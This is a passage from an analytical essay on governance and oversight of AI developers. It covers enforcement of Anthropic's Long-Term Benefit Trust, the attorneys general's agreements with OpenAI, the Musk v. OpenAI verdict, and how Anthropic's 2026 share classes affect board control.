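The 2025 law strengthens the lawyers' side of this argument by making an enforcer a fiduciary when it uses its power, unless the agreement says otherwise, as Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) explains. An investor that sued the trustees would have to act for the Trust's purpose rather than for its own returns, and the trustees could ask the judge to dismiss a case brought for the wrong reason. Another section of the Delaware Code, *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts* (2026),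 allows changes to a trust's purpose only through specified legal procedures, so an enforcer could not have the word "humanity" removed without following them.

The law also adds a default rule that some changes to a purpose trust made without a judge need the written consent, or at least the written non-objection, of every enforcer then serving. If the company counts as an enforcer and the agreement does not displace this rule, the company could block some changes the trustees wanted. Anthropic's agreement has its own amendment procedure, which may well displace the rule.

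A more serious weakness is that the people who can sue have little reason to complain about passive trustees. The Trust took fifteen months to fill its third board seat. An enforcer could have asked the Court of Chancery to order the trustees to elect someone, and if the judge agreed that the delay breached their duties, the seat might have been filled a year earlier. But the company's managers and investors had more influence over the board while the seat was empty. Trustees are much more likely to be sued for doing too much than for doing too little. A drafter could fix this by naming an additional enforcer with no stake in the company, such as a retired judge or a university.

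### The attorneys general

A state attorney general can investigate a charity's directors and, on the public's behalf, ask a court to stop them from misusing its assets. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in that state. No public official has an equivalent role for Anthropic's Trust, because it is a noncharitable purpose trust.

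Both officials had used this power before OpenAI signed anything. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after reports that the nonprofit would lose control of the business. Her office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, the bank from the stockholder agreement case. The review lasted more than a year, and partway through it OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. This remains the clearest example of outsiders using legal pressure to change an AI developer's governance, and it happened without a lawsuit.

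The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) turned that one-time influence into continuing rights. The Foundation must give the state at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of OpenAI Class N stock
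- moving either headquarters out of California

A notice must contain all the material facts. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not start. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. or on a weekend counts from the next business day. California can also demand more information and hire experts to review the deal at the Foundation's expense.

The attorney general is entitled only to notice of a proposed sale. To block the sale, the state has to persuade a judge that the Foundation's directors would breach their duties by agreeing to it. The notice is still valuable because the attorney general already has legal standing to bring that case, and three weeks is enough time to prepare it.

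The list does not cover the release of a model, a serious security failure or a weaker testing policy. The memorandum requires advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority but does not specify how far in advance. Material amendments to the contract behind the committee's veto only have to reach the state "promptly", which could mean after they take effect. Delaware secured advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", a broader category, but its announcement does not specify a number of days either.

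Meetings with California's attorney general may fill some of these gaps. Senior people from the company must be available every quarter, and more often if needed, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must agree on an agenda beforehand and provide timely information about its operations. An official who had read about the Hugging Face break-in could put it on the next quarter's agenda and ask who had told the SSC what, and when.

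The memorandum sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court but lists no penalties. The state could presumably ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep a promise, such as supplying the Foundation with staff. The state's decision not to object to the restructuring also depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, and the state reserved all its rights. If OpenAI had misled it about something important, the attorney general could argue that the state was free to object after all. This argument is probably more useful as a threat than in court, because a judge would be reluctant to undo a restructuring after investors had committed many billions of dollars on the strength of it.

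Neither office appears to have sued OpenAI under these agreements by December 2026. Regular meetings and private warnings would leave no public trace, so the lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence of how closely the officials are watching. When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. If he is right, the attorneys general are the main people left to enforce OpenAI's promises. But they are elected politicians with many other duties, and OpenAI and a future California attorney general can agree to end the memorandum at any time.

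### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose as a private citizen. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). After withdrawing an earlier case from a California state court, he sued in federal court in August 2024. By the trial, his two main claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were that they had breached a charitable trust, by using money given for a charity to build a business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

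Musk sought remedies well beyond anything in the attorneys general's agreements. OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion into the nonprofit, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company.

Donors usually cannot sue over how a charity spends their gifts, because overseeing that spending is the attorney general's job. Musk argued that he could sue because he had given the money for a specific purpose and on specific conditions. OpenAI replied, among other things, that much of the money had reached the nonprofit through intermediaries. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument and let the charitable trust claim go to trial. Her ruling does not bind other judges, but it gives some support to donors who put their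 conditions in writing.

The case then depended on whether Musk had sued in time. A claim for breach of a charitable trust has a three-year time limit, so Musk was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* describes each side's timeline. OpenAI said his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had openly created the for-profit business in 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the removal of the caps on profit. The judge had twice refused to end the case on this ground because the facts were in dispute.

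On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge had the final decision, and she accepted the verdict at once. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to the Miami Herald. She warned that the appeal Musk planned would be difficult, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

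The jurors did not decide the main question, whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not decide the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival. A ruling that someone sued too late does not approve what the defendant did, so the verdict did not create the precedent for looting charities that Musk complained of afterward.

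The outcome shows how badly a time limit fits a change as gradual as OpenAI's. A court may tell a donor who sues at the first step that nothing has gone wrong yet, but waiting until the last step risks a ruling that the trouble began years ago. The pension fund in the Moelis case lost for a similar reason. An overseer in this position could ask the company to sign a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the time limit while the two sides talk.

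Musk's case was also a poor test of private enforcement. He ran a competing AI company, and few other donors could have paid for the lawsuit. Anthropic's critics could not bring a similar case, because the company raised its money from investors and has no donors who could claim that it broke a charitable trust.

### xAI and the absence of an overseer

Musk set up his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. xAI had dropped the status by May 9, 2024, while his first lawsuit against OpenAI was pending. The public learned of the change in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records.

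xAI had no trust or nonprofit entitled to hear of the change beforehand. Its stockholders could have objected, but Musk controlled the company, and people outside it had no right that a court could enforce. By the time CNBC published its story, the change was more than a year old.

OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to remove the public benefit from its charter, and California would have to receive notice 21 days before the Foundation gave that approval. At Anthropic, the board would have to propose the change before stockholders could vote on it. In 2020, Delaware dropped its requirement of a two-thirds vote to leave PBC status, so by default a majority of the voting stock would then be enough. The trustees' best chance to stop the change would be the board vote, provided they had filled all their board seats.

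## Anthropic's 2026 stock listing and the Trust's powers

Anthropic rewrote its charter twice between September and November 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The September version simplified the private company's rules and slightly increased the power of the directors the Trust elects. The version for the listing, which closed on November 20, added one share class for the co-founders and another for employees.

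### The September charter

The charter that loops examined gave the board seven seats. The Trust elected four directors, the common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the investors holding voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the Trust's right to four seats to February.

Under the old rule, certain matters needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. The Trust's directors, with four votes out of seven (57%), would have been one vote short of that threshold. The September charter dropped this rule but left Razavi a smaller power. A simple board majority could issue stock, but some issues, such as shares for a new employee option plan, would trigger existing investors' protections against dilution if she did not approve them. The investors' rights agreement was private at the time, and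 loops suspected that it gave her further powers.

The chief executive's power to break ties matters only when a seat is empty or a director is absent or recused, because seven directors cannot tie if they all vote. The Trust's majority is one vote. If Anthropic were negotiating a large contract with Novartis, for example, Vas Narasimhan would have to recuse himself because he runs that company. The other six directors could then split three to three, and Dario Amodei would decide.

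The September charter also entitles the Trust to notice before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model, or before a majority of its shares changes hands. A majority share sale is easy to identify, but a model's capability has to be measured, so the trustees' right to notice of a model transfer depends on the accuracy of the test. If Anthropic's own staff run the test and the score is mistakenly low, the trustees would not be notified and would have no particular reason to ask. A careful drafter would define the threshold using a published test or require notice of every transfer of an unreleased model.

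### Five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 and amended it on November 2. The table shows the share classes described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
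| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Electing and removing four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

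The Trust's Class T stock has no vote on general matters, which include stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. On September 17, Anthropic combined the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one without changing the Trust's seats on the board.

The Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so an investor who buys 10% of them has 4.99% of that vote and no say over the Trust's four directors. The co-founders hold the other 50.1%. Under Delaware's default rule the candidates with the most votes win, so the co-founders can fill all three general seats even if one investor buys every Class A share.

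Anthropic warns that Class A holders' votes will normally not affect the outcome of stockholder decisions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

The single Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. Class N stock gains votes when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. Before the listing, such sales could have shrunk the founders' share of the vote, but now they only divide the other 49.9% among more Class A shares.

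### How the co-founders use their share

A limited liability company, the Founder LLC, holds the Class F share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists its seven initial members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. A majority of the members still in the LLC decides how it votes.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A split. For example, three founders might support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstain, while Class A holders vote 70% to 30% against it. The Class F votes would then also split 70 to 30 against, and the proposal would fail by that margin. An investor with 10% of Class A would in effect decide 10% of the outcome, about twice its usual weight. Public stockholders can therefore win a general vote against some of the founders,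 but only when the founders are deadlocked.

The LLC's members do not include Ben Mann, who is usually listed as one of Anthropic's founders. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder. Class E stock excludes co-founders, so if Mann counts as one for that purpose too, he has no vote through either class.

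The seven members control much more of Anthropic than the roughly one-tenth they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, for a group total of roughly 1.7 billion. The company appears to have about 17 billion shares, since the 846.8 million it put into a fund for charitable giving and other support for its mission were about 5% of the company. Each member has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg, a co-founder can keep a say in the Class F vote even after giving away 98% of their equity.

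Under this pledge, most of any gain the founders made from a faster launch would go to charity, which makes them a little more like the trustees, who may own no stock. But each founder would keep about 48 million shares, worth roughly $4 billion at the price on November 20. Giving shares away also does not always disperse their votes. Rijo reports that the exhibits to the prospectus include two irrevocable proxies, documents that let someone else vote an owner's shares, in which charities give their votes to Dario Amodei.

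### The investors' lost seat

Before the listing, investors with preferred stock chose one director. Stockholders now fill that seat in the general vote, as they do the two common seats, so the co-founders can choose all three. Public stockholders did not get a representative of their own.

The change also weakens the Trust when one of its seats is empty. Under the September charter, the Trust's three remaining directors could still win a vote by persuading the investors' director, who might side with them if, for example, the founders wanted to spend a great deal on a risky project. Now all three of the other directors depend on the founders for their seats. If the chief executive's tie-break still applies, the founders' side wins whenever the two sides disagree while a Trust seat is empty. This matters because the trustees have been slow to fill vacancies.

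Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. If the approval has to come from the company or its founders, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats on their own, and their majority depends on people they are supposed to oversee. Even if approval is almost always given, the requirement could influence the trustees' choice, because they would have little reason to propose someone they expected to be refused.

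### What public investors accepted

Companies with more than one class of voting stock usually let founders sell most of the business while keeping most of the votes. Large investors have opposed this for years because they supply the money and cannot replace managers who waste it. Their opposition has had little effect on companies going public. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US listings in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

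Ritter also found that technology companies with unequal voting rights beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class of shares trailed by 2.4 points. This is reasonable evidence against the claim that founder control ruins returns, but weaker evidence that it causes good ones, because investors are more likely to accept poor voting terms from a company they already expect to do well.

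Anthropic argues in its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of its mission, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters article. If Class A holders could elect three directors and pass stockholder proposals, they might press the company to release models sooner. The founders' 50.1% prevents that, but it doesn't stop the founders themselves from releasing models too soon, so the argument depends on the Trust's ability to restrain them.

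Investors accepted the terms. The public offering raised about $81 billion at $83 a share, before the banks sold extra shares, and the price closed about 7% higher on November 20. The founders' control may still have lowered the offering price, but nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for with ordinary votes.

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners also bought a total of $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic but cannot use any of those shares to vote on directors.

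These companies have other ways to apply pressure. Zinner describes supplier contracts that set when Anthropic can draw financing, which milestones release payments and what happens if it misses rent. Google's purchase of about $10 billion of stock halved the further financing Anthropic can request from it, to $10 billion. If the board held back a model for safety reasons, Anthropic might lose revenue and, with it, some conditional funding. There is no evidence that a supplier has used its contract to pressure Anthropic this way, but in 2023 Microsoft had enormous influence over OpenAI without a vote on its board.

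The cash from the listing gives Anthropic's directors some room to resist. The company estimated that it would keep about $117 billion after costs. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments falls due in the year from September 30, so the proceeds would cover them with more than $46 billion left over. On these figures, Anthropic could afford a delay of several months. A permanent retreat from advanced models would be much harder, because its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period.

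### Blocking decisions without managing the company

Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Bilanz published the article in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The prospectus stated that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. According to Popular AI, their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice.

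Both descriptions can be true. The trustees cannot order Anthropic to cancel a product, but the Trust's directors can vote it down with four votes out of seven, and the trustees can replace those directors if they dislike their decisions. The trustees therefore have blocking power, but only through directors who owe their duties to the company and may disagree with them.

The Trust also has a more direct veto over charter amendments that would damage Class T's special rights. If the founders tried to cut the Trust's board seats from four to two by an ordinary amendment, the trustees could block it. This is consistent with the prospectus's denial, since protecting one's own board seats is not managing the business.

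OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release without the agreement of the company's directors. At Anthropic, if the trustees wanted another three months of testing and the three founder-elected directors wanted to sell the model now, all four of the Trust's directors would have to vote for delay. If one was unconvinced, the trustees would have to decide whether a disagreement about one model justified removing a director, and the replacement would still have to consider the evidence with an open mind.

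The trustees' directors would also be voting against the company's declared plans. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic commits to using AI to build better AI because it believes its business will otherwise lose to rivals, and it treats any slowdown as something the whole industry would have to do together. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down the danger and its own willingness to bear costs for safety. Directors of a PBC are still free to choose a costly delay, but they could defend that choice more easily to stockholders and managers if Anthropic had plainly told investors in the prospectus to expect such delays.

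A listing also limits what trustees can do with a notice. At a private company, an overseer who hears of a dangerous model transfer might warn the press if no confidentiality agreement prevents it. At a listed company, advance word of a major deal is likely to be inside information, and trustees who leaked it could breach securities law as well as their agreements. Notice is therefore useful mainly for alerting the Trust's directors, which is another reason to keep all four seats filled.

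### Overruling the Trust

The 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust.

Two share classes make this possible. The founders vote through Class F, and a majority of the LLC's members decides their vote. Employees vote through Class E, which Popular AI describes as voting on specified protections. The founders therefore need the employees' support in addition to their own 50.1%. In its November amendment, Anthropic moved the creation of Class E from the completion of the offering to immediately before it.

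This arrangement can work as a failsafe. Trustees choose their own successors and no outsider can vote them out, so a company needs some remedy if they become corrupt or stop doing their job. Founders and employees have reasons to care about the mission, and they know the technology far better than a pension fund does. Investors, who held a large part of this power under the 2024 charter, have a clearer interest in removing an obstacle to profit. If the founders abandoned the mission, employees who still believed in it could refuse to help them remove the Trust.

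The objection is that the Trust oversees the work of these same founders and employees. Suppose the trustees elect directors who hold back a new model for a year. The founders believe a rival will release something worse in the meantime, so they ask the employees to vote to override the Trust. The founders manage the company that employs these voters and sets their pay, and many of the voters own ordinary stock that would fall in value during the delay. An employee might honestly think the trustees are wrong, but their job, pay and any stock they own would also give them reasons to think so.

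Such a vote could be as one-sided as the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, which about 96% of OpenAI's employees signed. If Anthropic's staff were as united against the Trust, they would meet almost any supermajority threshold, and the founders would have a lawful way to act on that opposition. A high threshold for Class E protects the trustees when employees are divided, but does little for them in a crisis like OpenAI's.

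Employees also lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival, according to Rijo. The rule sensibly keeps a competitor's staff from voting on Anthropic's governance, but it also removes some likely defenders of the Trust. A safety researcher who resigned in protest would often find the most suitable job at another AI company, and by taking it would lose their vote on the protections they cared about. Over time, the people who disagree most strongly with management are likely to be underrepresented among Class E holders.

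The founders in particular could gain from an override. If Class T disappeared while Class F remained, the general vote would presumably fill all seven board seats, and the founders could win every one, replacing an independent majority with directors they had chosen. The drafters could have reduced this temptation by requiring an override to install new trustees instead of returning the seats to the general vote.

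The listing seems to have made the Trust safer from outside investors but more exposed to insiders. That is probably a bad trade, because the Trust's hardest task would be restraining the company's own leaders, although much depends on how independently employees would vote.

Outsiders can now read the trust agreement, an agreement among the founders, and five charter and bylaw documents, all of which are exhibits to the prospectus. loops had also asked Anthropic to publish the voting agreement. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits lists a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. It also lists no separate information agreement with the Trust, so the exact terms on which trustees can request documents may still be private.

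### When the founders leave

The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then it keeps its full 50.1%, even as the group shrinks. Four members must agree on a vote when there are seven, but only two when there are three. Two people, possibly the Amodei siblings, could then decide every general vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

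After Class F ends, only Class A holders have the general vote. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. Seven directors would presumably form groups of two, two and three.

Companies once adopted staggered terms mainly to slow down hostile takeovers. Most large American companies have since returned to electing every director each year, because investors want to be able to replace a board that performs badly. Anthropic has a different concern, and has long warned that AI could fall into the hands of authoritarian governments or criminals.

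As long as the Trust keeps its four seats, staggered terms make little difference to who controls the board. A buyer of every Class A share could eventually elect three directors but would still be outvoted four to three. The terms would matter much more if the Trust had lost its stock. The buyer could then replace at most three directors at the first annual meeting and would need a second to get a majority. The other directors would have about a year to find a better buyer, go to court or ask a government to intervene.

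Staggered terms also carry a risk for the Trust, because stockholders then normally need cause to remove a director. If the terms cover the Trust's directors, the charter must state that the Trust can still remove them without cause. Otherwise, the trustees would lose their quickest way to act when the founders leave, and a director who ignored them could stay for up to three years.

Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. This fits the board's makeup, since the Trust would have four directors and scattered public investors would have elected three. The trustees' qualifications would then matter more than they do now. Mowshowitz complains that the Trust is a governance body rather than an AI safety body, but this is less of a problem while the founders, several of whom are AI researchers, can supply the expertise.

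### If the Trust's stock changes hands

Class T stock has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone with no obligation to the mission gains control of it. The company says it did this to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

In that case, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protection is weak because the standard for balancing that purpose against profit is lenient. A hostile owner of Class T could elect four directors who considered humanity's long-term benefit at each meeting and then regularly chose profit. Tight restrictions on who may receive the stock would protect the public benefit purpose better than a duty on directors chosen by a bad owner.

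### A controlled company

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the Trust elects most of the company's directors, so independent directors do not have to control board nominations. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the nominating and governance committee. This result is odd because the Trust exists to provide independent oversight, yet its power exempts the company from a rule about independence.

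The practical effect on board elections is small because the founders can already decide who fills the three general seats, and the committee cannot choose the Trust's directors. An independent committee might have suggested different candidates for the general seats, but the founders could have rejected them.

The effect on the Trust itself may be larger. Zinner reports that the trustees elect new trustees by majority vote after giving advance notice to the same committee. Anthropic's president sits on that committee and therefore learns of candidates before they are appointed. The notice gives the committee no veto, and there are good reasons for it, such as checking for conflicts of interest. But trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and a trustee who needs colleagues' votes every year might prefer that management had no opportunity to comment on candidates in private.

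Anthropic could easily remove this concern by leaving its executives off the committee or having them step out when it discusses trustees. The controlled-company exemption is optional. If the Trust lost its stock while Class F remained, Anthropic would probably still qualify as a controlled company, because the founders would then hold a majority of the votes for every director.

### The safety and risk committee

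Anthropic also created a board committee on safety and risk, which Nasdaq does not require. In October 2026 its two members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The Trust had elected both, and neither was a founder or employee. On membership alone, the committee compares well with the first version of OpenAI's safety committee, which included Altman.

A board committee normally has only the authority its board gives it, which a board majority can revoke. The committee's value therefore depends on what the board has delegated. If it receives every serious test result directly from the staff and can delay a release until the full board meets, it could give the trustees much of what OpenAI's Foundation gets from its committee. If it only reviews management's reports a few times a year, it would probably learn of a problem only after the important decisions had been made.

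The committee's small size is a weakness. If one of its two members is away, the other must work alone, and both have other demands on their time. Neither has a technical background in AI. The trustees could elect an experienced AI safety researcher to the next vacant board seat, and the board could then add that director to the committee. This would also give the Trust a fourth vote on the board and someone able to question Anthropic's engineers about their evidence.
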